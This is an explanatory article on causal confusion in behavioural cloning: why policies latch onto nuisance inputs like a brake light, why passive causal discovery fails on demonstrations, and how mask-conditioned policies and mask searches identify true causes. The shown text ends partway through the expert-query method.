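# Recovering causal structure from interventional experiments in imitation learning

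## Why does an imitator need to know what caused the expert's actions?

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver or a person guiding a robot arm by remote control. The recordings pair each observation X, which lists what the sensors registered at one moment, with the action A that the expert took at that moment. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses supervised learning to fit a function, called the policy, that predicts A from X with as little error as possible. The machine then carries out the action the policy predicts.

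A policy fitted in this way can rely on inputs that accompany the expert's actions without causing them. One remedy is to find the real causes by experiment. The experimenter can hide some of the inputs, let the resulting policies act, or ask the expert what to do in chosen situations, and then keep the inputs that matter. These experiments are interventional because the experimenter changes something instead of only reading the recordings.

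An imitator needs to know what caused the expert's actions because control differs from prediction. In ordinary supervised learning, the examples a model receives after training resemble its training data. A cloned policy may encounter different observations because its own actions affect what it observes next. If it steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows a car slightly too far left, and a competent driver's recordings contain few such images. This difference between the states in the demonstrations and those the learned policy encounters is called distribution shift, or covariate shift in the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025).

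Small errors can grow under distribution shift. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates the standard worst-case result: if a policy errs with probability ε at each step, an episode of T steps can contain on the order of T²ε errors, because one early mistake can cause errors at every later step. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, T²ε is 100, or an error at every step. If mistakes did not spread, the expected number would be Tε, or 1. Plain cloning often does far better than the worst case, so it is more useful to ask what makes a particular policy fragile.

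### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two networks of identical design learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B receives the same image without the dashboard. Both networks reach a low training error, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learned to brake only when the light is on. This is an example of causal confusion, or causal misidentification, in which a cloned policy fails because it relies on inputs that correlate with the expert's actions but do not cause them.

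The example is a thought experiment, but invented numbers help explain how such a bad policy can look so good. Suppose that in every 200 frames the expert brakes for one run of 20 frames, always because a pedestrian is ahead, and that the light in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" then gets only two frames wrong: the first frame of the run, when the pedestrian has appeared but the light is still off, and the first frame after the run, when the road is clear but the light is still on. The rule is therefore right 99 per cent of the time, and it does equally well on recordings held back from training, because the expert was driving in those too.

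On the road, a car following the same rule never brakes, because the light is off when the car starts and comes on only after braking.

### One time step as a causal graph

A causal graph makes the mistake precise. De Haan and his co-authors split the observation into n separate inputs, X₁ to Xₙ, and assume for the moment that each one carries a distinct factor of the scene. They write Z for the previous state and the previous action together. For the car, with two inputs, the graph of one time step looks like this:

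```
Z (previous state  ───►  X1 (pedestrian ahead)  ───►  A (brake or not)
   and action)     ───►  X2 (brake light)             no arrow from X2
```

Z influences all the current inputs, but only some of them influence the expert's action. The others, called nuisance variables, correlate with the action but do not cause it. Z causes the correlation between the brake light and braking. A pedestrian in the previous frame made the expert brake, which turned on the light. The same pedestrian is probably still there in the current frame, making the expert brake again.

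A graph of this kind becomes a structural causal model once each variable has a function that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. For the expert's action, the function is A = f(causes of A, noise). An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x regardless of its causes. It deletes the arrows that lead into X and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

The probability that the expert brakes when the light is observed to be on can differ greatly from the probability when someone turns the light on. In the invented recordings, the light is on in 20 frames and the expert brakes in 19 of them, so p(brake | light on) is 0.95. Suppose someone wires the light to a switch and turns it on at random moments. The expert still brakes only for pedestrians, so p(brake | do(light on)) is 0.10, the share of all frames in which the expert brakes.

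The same distinction applies to the whole observation, and it explains why p(A | do(X)) stays the same under distribution shift. When the imitator drives, the history Z changes. This changes the distribution of observations the policy receives, and it can change any association that depends on Z. The expert's function f does not change, because an expert placed in state x would act the same way no matter who had driven the car there. Cutting the arrows into X leaves only this function, so a policy that matches p(A | do(X)) acts as the expert would in the states the imitator reaches, including those absent from the recordings.

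Spencer and colleagues object to the causal vocabulary. If no unseen variable influences both the observation and the action, then p(A | do(X)) equals p(A | X), and cloning would recover the expert's behaviour without any causal analysis, given unlimited data, full coverage of the states and a flexible enough network. They attribute cloning's failures to too little data or to a network that cannot represent the expert. The resulting errors, they argue, are concentrated on inputs that predict the action well but feed the policy's own mistakes back to it.

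They are right about the equation for the graph above, and the brake-light data illustrate its consequences. Of the 200 frames, 179 show a clear road with the light off and 19 show a pedestrian with the light on. Only the two remaining frames, which are mixed cases, separate the rule "brake for the light" from the rule "brake for the pedestrian". Mixed cases would be enough to identify the right rule given unlimited recordings and a perfect fit, but with a real network they make up only 1 per cent of the loss. Knowing the causes makes up for this scarcity. Once the light is removed from the input, it no longer matters whether the light was on or off when a pedestrian appeared, so all 20 braking frames are evidence for the right rule.

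A mask is a vector of n zeros and ones that determines which inputs the policy can use. A one keeps an input and a zero hides it. Because each input either has an arrow to A or has none, the same vector also encodes a candidate causal graph. For the car, the correct mask is (1, 0), which keeps the pedestrian and hides the light.

### What happened when the previous action became an input

De Haan and colleagues tested the thought experiment on five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. The other three were the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) and then recorded its behavior.

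The experiments compared policies trained on two versions of the observations. The confounded version included the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, this was an extra input number at a position unknown to the learner, and in the Atari games it was a small symbol printed on the screen. The original version had random noise in place of the number in MountainCar and Hopper, and left the Atari images unaltered. The networks had identical architectures and learned from the same demonstrations.

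In the original version, reward rose towards the expert's level as the number of demonstrations grew. In the confounded version, policies either needed many more demonstrations to reach that level or failed completely. This difference could not be predicted from the error on held-out demonstrations, which was close to zero in most cases for both versions. In Pong, the confounded policy had the lower held-out loss but earned less reward when it played.

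The researchers added the nuisance variable themselves, which makes the comparison clean but means it cannot show how often such variables appear unplanned. Some confounded policies caught up when they had more demonstrations, which fits both the causal diagnosis and that of Spencer and colleagues.

The 2019 paper reproduces driving results from Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, as evidence from a more natural setting. They cloned the navigation system of the video game Grand Theft Auto V from 2.5 million frames. Their policies received the view from the front of the car and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. One variant also drew the car's past positions on the plan. They tested each policy ten times in each of eight places not seen in training. The game's driver took over whenever the car got stuck or stood still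 for 30 seconds.

| Input | Perplexity on held-out data | Average distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity here means the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, so lower is better and values below 1 are possible. The policy with history predicted the expert's actions better than the one without, but it drove little more than half as far between interventions and collided almost twice as often. The spreads are wide, but the same pattern appeared in a second pair of policies, whose plan always had north at the top. History improved their perplexity from 0.969 to 0.853 but cut the distance between interventions from 235.85 to 96.70. Wang and colleagues themselves attributed the results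 to overfitting to the expert's data. De Haan and his co-authors read them as strong evidence of causal confusion, though the figures alone are not enough to decide between the two explanations.

### The failure in current robots

Models and datasets have grown a great deal since those networks were built, but the failure still occurs. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained model for robot control, on demonstrations of picking up a pen and putting it into a holder. The policy received camera images and readings of the robot's arm position, and it predicted how far to move the gripper from its current position. The table was 80 cm high in all the demonstrations.

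The policy succeeded in 30 of 30 trials with the table at 80 cm, but in none at 72 cm or 90 cm. A policy trained with the same cameras but without the arm readings succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at 80 cm, 30 of 30 at 72 cm, and 17 of 30 at 90 cm. The gripper's absolute height had reliably indicated its distance from the pen only because the table was always at the same height.

In a further test, the researchers kept the original policy but manually adjusted its arm reading to compensate for the change in table height. Success returned to 30 of 30 at both heights. This intervention on the trained policy shows that it was using the arm reading and ties the failure to that input. It does not show what the human operators had used, although they presumably watched the pen. The change in table height also came from the experimenters, not from the policy's own accumulated mistakes.

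More data of the same kind may not help. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained policies for a simulated robot arm on an effectively unlimited stream of new demonstrations. Giving the policy a history of 24 earlier states lowered its prediction error but could still make it worse at the task. Overfitting could not explain this, because the policy kept receiving new demonstrations. The paper gives two possible explanations and does not choose between them. One is causal confusion, in which the policy simply repeats its last action. The other is that a larger input space leaves more room for distribution shift of any kind. The demonstrations follow narrow paths by design, so even an unlimited supply may not cover the states a policy reaches when it strays. The result therefore does not contradict the argument of Spencer and colleagues about coverage.

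Dropping every suspicious input would discard some useful ones. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, found that adding arm readings to camera images lowered success on all six of their real robot tasks. Success at pressing a button, for instance, fell from 18 of 20 trials to 12. They trace this to the training process, in which the compact arm readings reduce the loss faster than the images do, so the policy learns too little from the images. When they weakened the training signal to the arm-reading part of the network at moments where the arm changes its motion, the policy with both inputs beat the camera-only policy on all six tasks.

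Giving a policy past observations can cause the same difficulty. In *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot had to move two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then press a button. Adding past images lowered its success rate from 40 to 25 per cent, and the robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper. But a policy without memory cannot tell the first handful from the second, and one given only a few selected moments from the past succeeded 65 per cent of the time. New inputs can also improve a policy. In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025), force sensors made a cloned policy gentler at pulling objects out of clutter.

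### Which inputs are causes?

So the choice has to be made separately for each input. The experiments must establish which of the n inputs directly cause the expert's action. These may differ from the inputs a trained policy uses, because a policy can depend on a reading that the task did not require, as the pen-picking robot shows. They may also differ from the inputs that bring the highest return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode. The expert might have ignored an input that would raise the return, or used one that adds nothing to it.

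Each of the n inputs either is or is not a cause of the expert's actions, so there are 2ⁿ possible masks, and recorded demonstrations alone often cannot identify the right one. There are four possible masks in the car example, where the inputs are the pedestrian and the brake light, and more than a billion for a robot with 30 inputs.

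## Why can recorded demonstrations not settle the question?

If we could tell from the recordings which inputs cause the expert's actions, we would not need to search through a billion masks. Passive causal discovery tries to infer a causal graph from data collected without intervening. It often fails on demonstrations, and more recordings may not help, because the problem is how each observation follows from the one before.

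### A test for causes in recorded data

The best-known method is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It relies on conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one does not help predict the other. For example, children's shoe size and vocabulary rise together, but among children of the same age, shoe size does not help predict vocabulary.

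As *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* explains, the algorithm starts by joining every pair of variables with an edge. It deletes an edge if the two variables are independent, either outright or given some set of the others. *Scalable Causal Structure Learning* lists the assumptions under which the result is correct, given enough data. There must be no hidden confounders. Given its direct causes, each variable must be independent of everything except its effects. The data must also satisfy faithfulness, meaning that every independence in them reflects the structure of the graph.

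In general, several graphs can fit the same independences, because the data may not determine which way an arrow points. In imitation, however, the observation comes before the action, so any arrow between them must run from the input Xᵢ to the action A. The previous state and action, Z, influence A only through the current inputs. De Haan and colleagues therefore need only one test per input. If the assumptions hold, Xᵢ causes A exactly when Xᵢ still helps to predict A once Z is known.

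Mutual information, written I(X; A), is the average reduction in uncertainty about A from learning X. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Conditional mutual information, I(X; A | Z), is the average reduction from learning X when Z is already known. *Deep causal learning for robotic intelligence* notes that it is zero when X and A are conditionally independent given Z.

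The test works on the invented braking data. Considered separately, the pedestrian provides 0.47 bits of information about braking and the brake light provides 0.40, so both look like plausible causes. Given Z, the pedestrian still provides 0.07 bits, but the light provides none because it only repeats the previous action. However, the pedestrian provides those 0.07 bits only because pedestrians appear and leave without warning.

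### When the past determines the input

Suppose instead that the current input follows exactly from the previous state and action. A car's offset from the centre of its lane equals its previous offset plus its last sideways move, and the expert always steers back towards the centre. Two situations occur equally often, with positive numbers to the right:

```
previous offset +2, last move -1  →  offset now +1  →  expert steers left
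previous offset -2, last move +1  →  offset now -1  →  expert steers right
```

The current offset X is the only cause of the steering A, and on its own it provides one bit of information about A. But the previous offset and the last move, together called Z, add up to the current offset, so measuring X adds no information about A for an analyst who already knows Z. I(X; A | Z) is therefore zero, and the PC algorithm deletes the true edge between X and A.

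An erratic expert would not change this, because the test needs randomness in how the offset arises. If the expert steered the wrong way one time in ten, the offset would carry 0.53 bits of information about the steering on its own, but still none given Z. If instead a gust of wind pushed the car to the opposite offset one time in ten, the offset would carry 0.47 bits given Z, and the algorithm would keep the edge.

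The deterministic version violates faithfulness because the data contain an independence that the graph does not imply. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) gives the general reason: the direct causes of a deterministic variable can replace it in any conditional distribution. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) finds that the PC algorithm removes too many edges from a chain of the same form. In the lane example, the algorithm would correctly delete the edge between the history and the steering, because the history acts only through the offset. But it would also delete the edge between the offset and the steering, leaving the steering with no cause.

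De Haan and his co-authors point out that such inputs are hard to avoid. A robot delivering a parcel to a certain room receives the room number at every step. The number affects its whole route, but the previous state contains the same number, so the test returns zero. Camera images also contain parts that never change, such as the car's frame around the windscreen. The frame probably does not matter to the driver, but the test would return zero even if it did.

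Faithfulness can also fail without any deterministic link to the past. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) mentions exclusive-or relations. Suppose an expert brakes when exactly one of two warning lamps is on, and each lamp is on half the time, independently of the other. Braking is then independent of each lamp taken alone, so the PC algorithm deletes the edge between each lamp and braking before it tests the lamps together.

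### The measurement in MountainCar

De Haan and colleagues ran the test on the confounded version of MountainCar. Two of its three inputs describe the car's state and cause the expert's action. The third, the previous action, is the nuisance variable.

| Input | Bits about the action | Bits about the action given Z |
|---|---|---|
| First state reading (cause) | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second state reading (cause) | 0.707 | 0.019 |
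| Previous action (nuisance) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

Without Z, the nuisance carries far more information than one of the true causes, so dropping the least informative input would remove a cause. Given Z, all three figures fall by more than 95 per cent, and the nuisance has the highest value. A threshold between 0.019 and 0.027 would keep the nuisance and reject both causes.

The order of those last three values probably means nothing. The previous action is part of Z by definition, so it cannot add information to Z, and its true value must be zero. The 0.027 bits are presumably estimation error, which is larger than the value for either cause. The true values for the causes should also be zero, because MountainCar's physics is deterministic.

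The 2019 paper concludes that passive discovery is inapplicable in such settings and that finding the causes requires active intervention. The measurement supports only the narrower claim that the test given Z fails. An analyst could instead leave Z out and test whether each input adds information given the other current inputs. This works on the braking data, where the pedestrian adds 0.07 bits given the light and the light adds none given the pedestrian. Like the argument of Spencer and colleagues, this test relies on recordings that cover all the states.

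In practice, this alternative is fragile. The 0.07 bits depend entirely on the two mixed frames. For a robot with 30 inputs, the analyst would have to estimate how much information each input adds to the other 29. Inputs can also determine one another. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* expects nearly deterministic relations between neighbouring points on a grid, as in measurements of the Earth's climate, and neighbouring pixels in a camera image are similar. If two pixels always match, neither adds information to the other, so the test would discard both even if they showed the pedestrian.

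Several researchers have tried to adapt causal discovery to deterministic relations. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) describes one method that removes the deterministic variables from the graph and others that add tests to detect them. Removing them would not help in MountainCar, because they include the causes the analyst wants to find. Detecting them would give the analyst a reason not to trust a zero, but it would not show whether the arrow exists.

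### Random actions as small experiments

Recordings become more informative if the demonstrator sometimes acts at random. Suppose the driver in the braking data taps the brake for no reason in a tenth of the frames with a clear road. Each tap is a small experiment on the light, and about 19 of every 200 frames then show the light on and the road clear, up from one without the taps. The driver brakes no more often in those frames than in other clear-road frames, which is evidence that the light has no effect on braking.

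The taps do not fix the test given Z, because Z includes the previous action and therefore every tap. In the lane example, a random swerve would change the offset, but an analyst who knew about the swerve could still calculate the offset. The taps do improve ordinary cloning and the comparison among current inputs, since both depend on mixed cases.

Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, studied this kind of deliberate randomness in three simulated tasks. In Two-Door, agents must open a red door and then a blue one. In Navigation, they must reach their goals without colliding. In Giveway, two agents meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other, so one must back into a recess.

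At each step, each agent followed its expert policy with probability 1 − σ and took a random action with probability σ:

```
P(action | state) = (1 - σ) × expert policy + σ × random choice
```

Ghosh calls σ the interventional strength and used five main values from 0.01 to 0.99. The randomness addresses a hidden confounder, the agents' intentions, which are not recorded but can coordinate their moves. If every agent always follows its intentions, an analyst may be unable to separate the effects of moves that different agents make at the same moment. A random move is unrelated to anyone's intentions, so an analyst can isolate its effect.

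Ghosh then applied the PC algorithm and PCMCI, its extension for time series, and compared the resulting graphs with the true ones. Graph error fell as σ rose in nearly every combination of task, error measure and completeness of observation. The same trend appeared in Navigation with two, three and four agents. Across the datasets, the correlation between σ and graph error was −0.75.

The paper also derives an upper bound of J/√(Nσ) + ε on the error of the learned model's one-step predictions. Here N is the number of recorded transitions, J depends on the size of the problem, and ε is the error from the network's imperfect fit to the data. Raising σ from 0.01 to 0.25 divides the first term by five, which would otherwise take 25 times as many transitions. The derivation assumes a finite set of states, all of which the agents keep revisiting.

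Deterministic inputs were also a problem in Navigation, where each agent had 12 laser distance readings. A nearby agent affects several readings at once, so they partly determine one another. Graph error did not fall to zero in the tests with several agents, and Ghosh attributes this to a violation of faithfulness that random moves cannot fix.

These graphs show the causes of the next state. They can show that a door opened because an agent operated it, but not which input led the expert to operate it. Finding the causes of the expert's actions also calls for a different amount of randomness than finding the causes of the next state. At σ = 0.99, the expert policy chooses only one action in a hundred, so the recordings show a lot about how the world responds but almost nothing about which inputs the expert used.

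Ghosh warns that random actions can also disrupt the cooperation that the demonstrations are supposed to contain, most visibly in Giveway, and advises against adding them uniformly outside simulation without a separate safety layer. Random actions also have to be taken during recording, so they cannot help with demonstrations that already exist.

### The cost of a wrong mask

Ghosh also measured what happens when a model relies on a graph that contains mistakes. The models in this experiment predicted the next state, and a mask controlled how much of each input they received. There were 1,200 training runs, covering six combinations of task and observation, two network designs, five values of σ, five random seeds and four masks:

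- the true mask, taken from the simulator's causal graph
- the discovered mask, which came from PCMCI
- a corrupted mask, made by weakening 30 per cent of the discovered mask's entries and flipping 30 per cent
- an open mask, which let every input through.

The corrupted mask did worse than the open one in all six combinations. In five of them, its median error was 1.14 to 1.48 times that of the discovered mask. In the sixth, Navigation with partial observation, it was 51 times as high, at 0.38 of the variance in the predicted quantity compared with 0.008. The paper's main text gives 17.9 as the largest factor, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

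Correct masks brought smaller gains. In Navigation, the true mask reduced the error to 0.75 times that of the discovered mask with full observation and 0.90 times with partial observation. In Two-Door with full observation, the ratio was 0.96, but the "true" mask there let every input through, because different outputs depend on different inputs and a single mask cannot express that. Letting every input through therefore worked slightly better than using the mask PCMCI discovered.

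In a wider comparison of 1,240 models, an analyst could easily overrate the graph's benefit. When Ghosh tested the models on behaviour far from their training data, graph error and prediction error had a correlation of 0.59. But the correlation was 0.69 for a type of model that never received a graph, and the overall correlation disappeared once Ghosh held σ fixed, because random actions had improved both the graphs and the predictions. The graph did help in some cases with missing information. In a stretched version of Two-Door with partial observation, a model with a mask had 47% lower error than the model without a graph.

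These are one author's simulations of a different prediction task, so they are only suggestive for imitation. But a wrong mask is clearly risky in imitation too. A policy whose mask hides pedestrians cannot learn to brake for them, whereas a policy that receives every input may still learn to ignore the brake light.

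## How does a search over input masks work?

When an experimenter cannot tell from recordings which inputs caused the expert's actions, they can try different masks and compare the results. Training a separate policy for each of the 2ⁿ masks is impractical with 30 inputs, so de Haan and colleagues train a single network that can act under any mask. They then keep the network fixed and search for the best mask, either by running its policies in the environment or by querying the expert.

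### One network for every mask

The network is a mask-conditioned policy, which means that it receives the mask as well as the observation:

```
π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])
```

Here G is the mask and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so every hidden input becomes zero. The square brackets append the mask to the masked observation, so the network f takes 2n numbers as input. For a fixed G, f is an ordinary policy, π_G.

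Training follows behavioural cloning, but applies a random mask to the observation in each recorded observation-action pair. Each mask is drawn uniformly from all 2ⁿ possible masks, so each input independently has a 50% chance of being kept. The network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining inputs by minimising its prediction error. For discrete actions, this error is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. For continuous actions, it is the squared difference between the predicted action and the expert's.

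De Haan and colleagues released code for MountainCar, where the observation is the position, velocity and previous action. The network takes six numbers, three for the observation and three for the mask. With the default settings, training goes through 300 recorded steps about 2,000 times, so it pairs each step with each of the eight masks about 250 times.

The mask has to be an input to the network because a zero can mean two things. In the braking example, the light's value is zero both when the light is off and when the mask hides it. Suppose the mask hides the pedestrian. If the light is visible and off, the network should predict braking with probability 0.6 per cent, because the expert braked in one of the 180 frames with the light off. If the mask hides the light as well, the network should predict the overall rate of 10 per cent.

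Without G, the network would receive (0, 0) in both cases, and also when the road was visibly clear, where the right prediction is zero. It would have to make the same prediction for all of them, and the best one under uniform masks is 2.8 per cent, which is wrong in every case. With G attached, the inputs differ, so the network can make a separate prediction for each case.

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022), which trains image classifiers with parts of the image hidden, proves a general version of this result. For every mask that has positive probability in training, the predictions that minimise the cross-entropy are the true probabilities given the remaining inputs, so π_G approaches p(A | inputs kept by G). Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, argue that averaging over the hidden inputs in this way is the only removal method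 consistent with the axioms of probability.

The first stage estimates probabilities from the demonstrations, so it adds no causal knowledge. Training gives no sign that the policy whose only input is the brake light would drive badly.

Up to this point the procedure is the same as dropout on the inputs, a common technique that hides inputs at random during training so that a network does not depend too heavily on any one of them. After training, dropout runs the policy with every input visible. De Haan and his co-authors use dropout as a baseline, and their own method adds the search for a better mask.

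The proof assumes a perfect fit, which uniform masks make harder to achieve as n grows. With 30 inputs, 96 per cent of the draws keep between 10 and 20 of them. If the expert used only three, training will almost never include the right mask, because a draw keeps three inputs or fewer about four times in a million. The network must then extrapolate from other masks, and the right mask may score low only because the network had too little training with it.

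Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report what may be an extreme case of this in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*. They built the same training method into a policy for a simulated two-armed robot and applied random masks to 153,600 image features. Each feature had an even chance of being masked, so practically every training mask kept between 49 and 51 per cent of them. When they ran the policy with nothing masked, in a scene without the distracting objects used in training, it completed the task in 2 per cent of its attempts. They suggest that this was due to the amount of irrelevant data and the lack of training with nothing masked.

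One precaution is to change how training draws masks. If it first picked how many inputs to keep, with each number from 0 to 30 equally likely, and then picked which ones, masks with three inputs would make up one draw in 31. Another is to retrain a separate policy for the masks that matter most. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) includes a similar check on its comparison of rules for choosing which features to measure, which uses one mask-conditioned classifier. On one image dataset, the gap between two of the rules persisted when the researchers retrained a separate model for each selected set of features.

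### Searching by running the policies

The first search, policy execution, needs an environment in which the policies can act and a total reward for each episode, but no further help from the expert. It keeps one weight wᵢ for each input, and a high weight means that policies using that input have tended to receive higher rewards.

1. Set all the weights to zero, so that each input has an even chance of being in the first mask.
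2. Draw a mask G at random, with probabilities that depend on the current weights.
3. Run π_G for one episode and record its return, R_G.
4. Add the pair (G, R_G) to the list of results.
5. Fit the weights again by linear regression, predicting the return from the zeros and ones of the mask, using every result so far.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for N episodes, then output the most probable mask.

The network does not change during the search. Each episode tests one input mask on the existing policy, so the method needs only a single number per episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead use rewards to learn the behaviour itself.

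De Haan and colleagues treat the likelihood of each mask as proportional to exp(R_G). They reason that the return contains information about good expert behaviour even when nobody can ask the expert. A policy that brakes for pedestrians should get a higher return than one that waits for a brake light. However, the search finds the inputs that bring the highest return, which need not be the ones the expert used. A cause of the expert's actions that has no effect on the reward would get a weight close to zero, and the final mask would keep or drop it by chance.

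Running the policies may also be dangerous. A reviewer of the paper by de Haan and colleagues asked whether running them in the real world would be safe, since they come from a learner, not the expert. In the car example, testing the mask that keeps only the light means putting a car that never brakes on the road.

### From a score to a probability for each input

Step 2 needs a rule that turns weights into probabilities. The linear regression gives each mask a score, which is its predicted return:

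```
score(G) = ⟨w, G⟩ + b = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + ... + wₙGₙ + b
```

The constant b is the predicted return when the mask hides everything. The search should mostly draw masks with high scores, but it should sometimes draw others, because early scores rest on a few noisy episodes. De Haan and his co-authors formalise this as a trade-off. They look for the distribution with the highest value of the expected score plus τ times the entropy, where entropy measures how evenly the distribution spreads over the masks. The number τ, called the temperature, sets how much the spread is worth. The solution is a standard result in reinforcement learning:

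```
p(G) = exp(score(G)/τ) / sum over all masks G′ of exp(score(G′)/τ)
```

The denominator has 2ⁿ terms, but the linear score makes it easy to compute. The constant b appears in every term, above and below the line, so it cancels. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the numerator becomes exp(w₁G₁/τ) × ... × exp(wₙGₙ/τ). The denominator also splits into factors. With two inputs, its four terms are

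```
1 + exp(w₁/τ) + exp(w₂/τ) + exp((w₁+w₂)/τ)  =  (1 + exp(w₁/τ)) × (1 + exp(w₂/τ))
```

and the same factorisation works for any n. The whole distribution is therefore a product with one factor for each input, which means that the search can decide on each input independently. The probability of keeping input i is

```
p(Gᵢ = 1) = exp(wᵢ/τ) / (1 + exp(wᵢ/τ)) = σ(wᵢ/τ)
```

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. An input with a positive weight is more likely in than out, so the most probable mask keeps exactly the inputs whose weights are positive. The temperature affects which masks the search tries along the way, but for a given set of weights it has no effect on this final choice.

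### A worked example

The following returns are invented. The inputs, in order, are position, velocity and the previous action, as in the confounded version of MountainCar. Position and velocity are the true causes. The last column gives the scores from a linear regression on all eight results.

| Mask | Inputs kept | Return | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | 0 | 3.75 |
| 100 | position | 20 | 33.75 |
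| 010 | velocity | 30 | 41.25 |
| 110 | position, velocity | 100 | 71.25 |
| 001 | previous action | 5 | −16.25 |
| 101 | position, previous action | 10 | 13.75 |
| 011 | velocity, previous action | 15 | 21.25 |
| 111 | all three | 40 | 51.25 |

Because the table contains every mask once, the least-squares weight of an input is the average return with it minus the average return without it. For position this is 42.5 − 12.5 = 30, for velocity it is 46.25 − 8.75 = 37.5, and for the previous action it is 17.5 − 37.5 = −20. The chosen mask is 110, which keeps position and velocity because their weights are positive and drops the previous action because its weight is negative.

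With τ = 10, the probabilities of keeping the inputs are σ(3) ≈ 0.95, σ(3.75) ≈ 0.98 and σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. If the search continued, it would draw mask 110 in about 82 per cent of the episodes and 111 in about 11 per cent. With τ = 100, the probabilities would be 0.57, 0.59 and 0.45, so the search would choose masks almost at random. With τ = 1, it would almost never try a mask other than 110. The right temperature depends on the scale of the rewards. If every return were ten times as large, τ would also have to be ten times as large for the search to behave the same way.

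A real search starts with much less information. The code from de Haan and colleagues uses τ = 10 and ridge regression, a form of linear regression that pulls the weights towards zero. Suppose the first three masks it draws are 101, 010 and 110, with the returns in the table.

| Episode | Mask | Return | Weights afterwards | Best mask so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 000 |
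| 2 | 010 | 30 | −4, 4, −4 | 010 |
| 3 | 110 | 100 | 17.3, 18.2, −18.2 | 110 |

A single episode provides no differences to fit, so the regression weights stay at zero, and the code leaves out any input whose weight is zero. After the second episode, the regression divides the difference of 20 equally among the three inputs, since all three changed at once. Position gets a negative weight even though it is a true cause. The third draw, mask 110, corrects this, but it had only about a one-in-seven chance of being drawn at that point.

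The answer after three episodes is right, but the data only partly support the reason for it. Each of the three masks kept exactly one of velocity and the previous action, so the results would look the same if velocity helped and the previous action did nothing, or if velocity did nothing and the previous action did harm. The regression divides the effect evenly between the two inputs, giving them equal and opposite weights. Only a mask that keeps both or neither, such as 111 or 100, can separate the two explanations, and at this stage the search has about a one-in-four chance of drawing one.

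### What the straight line leaves out

The linear model has n + 1 numbers to estimate, so 30 inputs require 31 estimates instead of more than a billion separate returns, one for each mask. Every episode also gives information about every input, because each mask either keeps it or hides it. In the 2018 workshop version of their paper, de Haan and colleagues also tried a search without the linear model, which ran masks one by one and kept the one with the best average return. This worked for MountainCar, which has eight masks, but only the search with the linear model succeeded in Hopper, which has 14 inputs and 16,384 masks.

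The linear model gives each input a single weight, regardless of which other inputs the policy sees. In the worked example, adding position raises the return by 20 when the policy sees nothing else, but by 70 when it also sees velocity. The weight of 30 is an average over four such cases. Adding the previous action raises the return from 0 to 5 when the policy sees nothing else, and does the most harm when the policy already sees position and velocity, which are all it needs, reducing the return from 100 to 40. Because the model averages over these differences, it predicts a return of 71.25 for the best mask, which actually gets 100.

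The errors do not matter here because the weights have the right signs, but in other cases the signs can be wrong. Suppose that a policy that sees position without velocity always drives the wrong way and earns 0, that mask 110 still earns 100, and that every other mask earns 40. The average return is then 35 with position and 40 without it, so position gets a weight of −5. Velocity gets 35 and the previous action −15. The search would choose 010, which earns 40, even though it tried 110, which earned 100.

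De Haan and colleagues defend the independence assumption by arguing that the search ends with a single mask, and a distribution concentrated on a single mask is always independent. This justifies the form of the answer, but the example shows that independent weights may not lead to the best mask. An easy safeguard is to keep the list of results and run both the chosen mask and the one with the highest recorded return a few more times.

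As the search draws more of its masks near its current best guess, its weights increasingly reflect the effect of each input near that mask. This helps if the guess is close to the right mask. Near the mask 110, for example, position is worth 70 and velocity 80, so the signs of the weights become clearer with each episode. If the guess is poor, sampling near it can keep the search from ever trying the combination that works.

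### Searching by asking the expert

The second search, expert query, compares the policies with the expert directly and needs no rewards. It is useful when the expert can say what they would do in a given state. The main problem is choosing which states to ask about. Asking about most states wastes the expert's time, because all the policies take the same action there.

1. Run the masked policies in the environment, drawing masks uniformly, and collect the states they reach.
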